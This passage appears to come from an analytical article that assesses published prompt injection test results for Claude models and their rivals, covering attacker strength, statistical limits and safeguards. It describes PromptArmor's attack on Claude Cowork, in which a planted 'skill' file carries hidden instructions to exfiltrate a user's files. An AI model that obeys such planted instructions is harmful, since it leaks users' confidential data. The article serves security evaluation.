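Neither column describes every customer. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran these tests, always uses the probes, so none of its users has the unprotected version. But some users do not use auto mode, and Anthropic gives no browser rate for the probes alone. Developers who build directly on the model get neither safeguard, according to VentureBeat. The browser tests also include no harmless tasks, so they cannot show how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted.

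Anthropic has released two more models since Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists a prompt injection section in the model's card. The scores in that section are comparable with Fable 5.1's only if Anthropic kept the environments, attacks and safeguards the same.

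### Attacks prepared on an older model

The Opus 5 card calls Anthropic's browser test adaptive, and VentureBeat describes the attacker as adapting in real time. According to the Fable 5.1 card, however, red-teamers (people paid to attack the system) first developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them against newer models. The Fable 5.1 card also no longer calls the test adaptive.

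That account covers only the 110-environment set. The 129-environment set also used red-teamers' attacks and ten attempts per environment, so its attacks probably came from the same source as those in the smaller set. If so, the test was static for Opus 5, and apparently for auto mode as well. Many of the twelve chatbot defences had passed static tests before Nasr and colleagues retested them.

It also makes the versions harder to compare. Opus 5 may resist injections in general much better than Opus 4.8, or attacks tuned to Opus 4.7 may fail on Opus 5 only because the two models differ. Either explanation would fit the numbers in the table. New attacks developed against Opus 5 would help distinguish between them.

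### What zero in 129 rules out

Even a perfectly fair test with no successes leaves some risk. Suppose each environment is an independent trial in which the attacker has a chance *p* of succeeding. The chance of no successes in 129 trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup>. The approximate 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{129}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{129}\approx\frac{3}{129}\approx 2.3\%$$

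A true rate above 2.3% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The rate here is the chance that at least one of ten attempts works in a new environment of the same kind. For the 110 environments in the later test, the corresponding limit is 3/110, or 2.7%. Dividing by all 1,290 attempts to get a limit of 0.23% would be wrong, because ten attempts at the same task on the same page are likely to fail for the same reason.

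Anthropic selected the environments, but the calculation treats them as a random sample of what users will meet. The company made sure the assistant always saw the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. However, the environments can include only the kinds of attack that the red-teamers thought of.

The calculation is even less reliable against an adaptive attacker, because *p* is no longer fixed. After 129 failures, such an attacker changes the method, and the new one might work almost everywhere. The upper limit can then be far too low. The stronger version of Shade broke Opus 4.6 in 11 of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 79%. The first version had broken it in none of what were probably the same 14, which would have given an upper limit of about 19%.

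### A stronger attacker in coding tests

Anthropic has not published a browser test of auto mode against an attacker that responds to it, but its coding tests suggest how much the results could change. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks than the old one. Gray Swan had trained both versions on the 40 scenarios used in the test, and each version had 200 attempts at each scenario. The rates below are shares of attempts, with thinking enabled.

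| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken by stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

Opus 5 ranked second of the four under the earlier attacker and last under the stronger one. Probes cut the number of successful attempts against it by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. The probes therefore help mostly against attackers who get only a few tries.

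Anthropic considers this threat model highly permissive, since a real attacker would not know the exact task in advance and repeated attempts would raise the risk of detection. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as the risk to an ordinary programmer, but it does not make the earlier 2.68% reliable. The table also cannot show what a stronger attacker would achieve in a browser, because the tests covered coding and used probes without auto mode's second layer.

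### When an older model answers

Some of the rates reported for Fable 5.1 mostly measure another model. Anthropic's newest products have classifiers that flag requests about hacking or biology, and an older model answers the flagged requests. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

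Opus 5's coding result probably changed for the same reason. Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios in Opus 5's own card, and in 2.68% of attempts and 27 of the 40 scenarios in the Fable 5.1 card. The second test counted answers from the older model, which served 57% of Opus 5's requests. The safeguard that sent requests to the older model was meant for a different danger, and it had apparently made the product more exposed to Shade's attacks.

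The browser test shows a milder version of this effect. Of the 29 successful attacks recorded for Fable 5.1, 20 were against Opus 4.8, which had taken over in only 11% of attempts. Attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts Opus 4.8 handled, compared with less than 1% of those Fable 5.1 handled itself. The difference may partly reflect which attacks triggered the classifiers, since those were not a random selection. The combined unprotected rate of 2.64% is the relevant one for users, because they cannot choose which model answers.

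### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

No other company has published figures comparable to these. OpenAI gave no success rate for the automated attacks on its Atlas browser assistant. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found one prompt injection result in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963 for connectors, which link the model to outside services. The test used attacks OpenAI already knew about, and the previous model had scored 0.998.

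If that score is the share of attacks resisted, GPT-5.5 failed 3.7% of the time. This matches Opus 5's unprotected browser rate only by coincidence, since the GPT-5.5 figure is for known attacks on connectors and the Opus 5 figure is for red-teamers' attacks on web pages. OpenAI's presentation also obscures the size of the change, because a fall in the score from 0.998 to 0.963 means the failure rate rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

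Google said Gemini 3 had increased resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure. Meta reported that its LlamaFirewall filters cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that Nasr and colleagues later used with a far stronger attacker. Meta's test measured the filters on simulated tasks, not in a browser product.

Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks collected in public competitions is the closest thing to a common test, and covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. In results Anthropic published with Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models faced the same attacks, this tenfold gap is much better evidence than a comparison of two companies' private tests. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose to 4.8% when the reported results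 included Gray Swan's newer attacks.

The competitions also affect the ranking, because attackers tailor their submissions to the models they face, and those models then tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark. Anthropic first flagged one such model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as not directly comparable, and later left out all models that had taken part. In the updated results, Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company.

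### An attack on Claude Cowork

Outsiders who attack a finished product usually report a single working attack rather than a success rate. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make it leak a user's confidential files. According to VentureBeat, the user had connected Cowork to a local folder, where the attacker had placed a file that looked like a harmless "skill" document but contained hidden instructions to send out other files from the folder. The attack worked against Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, and required no approval from the user.

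The attack is useful because it revealed a route for stealing files, though a single success cannot show how often such attacks would work. Cowork restricts which internet addresses the assistant can contact, but the stolen files left through an allowed address, Anthropic's own. The product's permissions were therefore weak, as well as the model's judgement.

Anthropic's browser scenarios would probably have missed PromptArmor's attack, because they deliver attacks through screenshots and web pages, and PromptArmor's arrived in a local file. Their score also counts successful injections but doesn't record which part of the product let the data out. Auto mode's check on outgoing actions might stop a similar theft today, but the finding that no attacks from malicious web pages succeeded is not evidence that it would.

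Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate a prompt injection. Simon Willison, who coined that term, objected that this was unfair to people who are not programmers. His objection matters for testing too, because a company that counts users' vigilance as a safeguard has to make its simulated users as inattentive as real ones.

### Better access and a stake in the result

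Anthropic can run tests that outsiders such as PromptArmor cannot. It can switch off safeguards that are always on in the released product, make hundreds of attempts without being locked out, and check in its own records which model answered. It has less access to the details of tests it does not control. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 4.6 did worse with extended thinking than without it, with attack success rates of 21.7% and 14.8% respectively after 100 attempts. Anthropic could not find out why, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret to stop developers from training on them.

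The company has a product to sell, and it chooses the test environments, the attacks and which result to announce. It trains its models on prompt injections in simulated web pages, then tests them on other simulated web pages. Although the test environments never appear in training, the two sets may resemble each other more than either resembles the new attacks that criminals devise.

Anthropic has published unfavourable results despite that conflict of interest. It reported the 90.93% result against its own model and adopted the stronger attacker as its main coding test. It also disclosed an error that outside readers of the original card could not have detected. Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" when the models had been thinking. After the correction, Opus 5's computer-use rate without thinking was 3.57% instead of 0.39%, and the attacker broke four scenarios instead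 of one.

Live contests have some of the advantages of both approaches, because outsiders devise the attacks and the company can see what happened. Anthropic ran one for a week on Opus 4.8. It was still setting up one for Opus 5 when it published a result of zero for that model.
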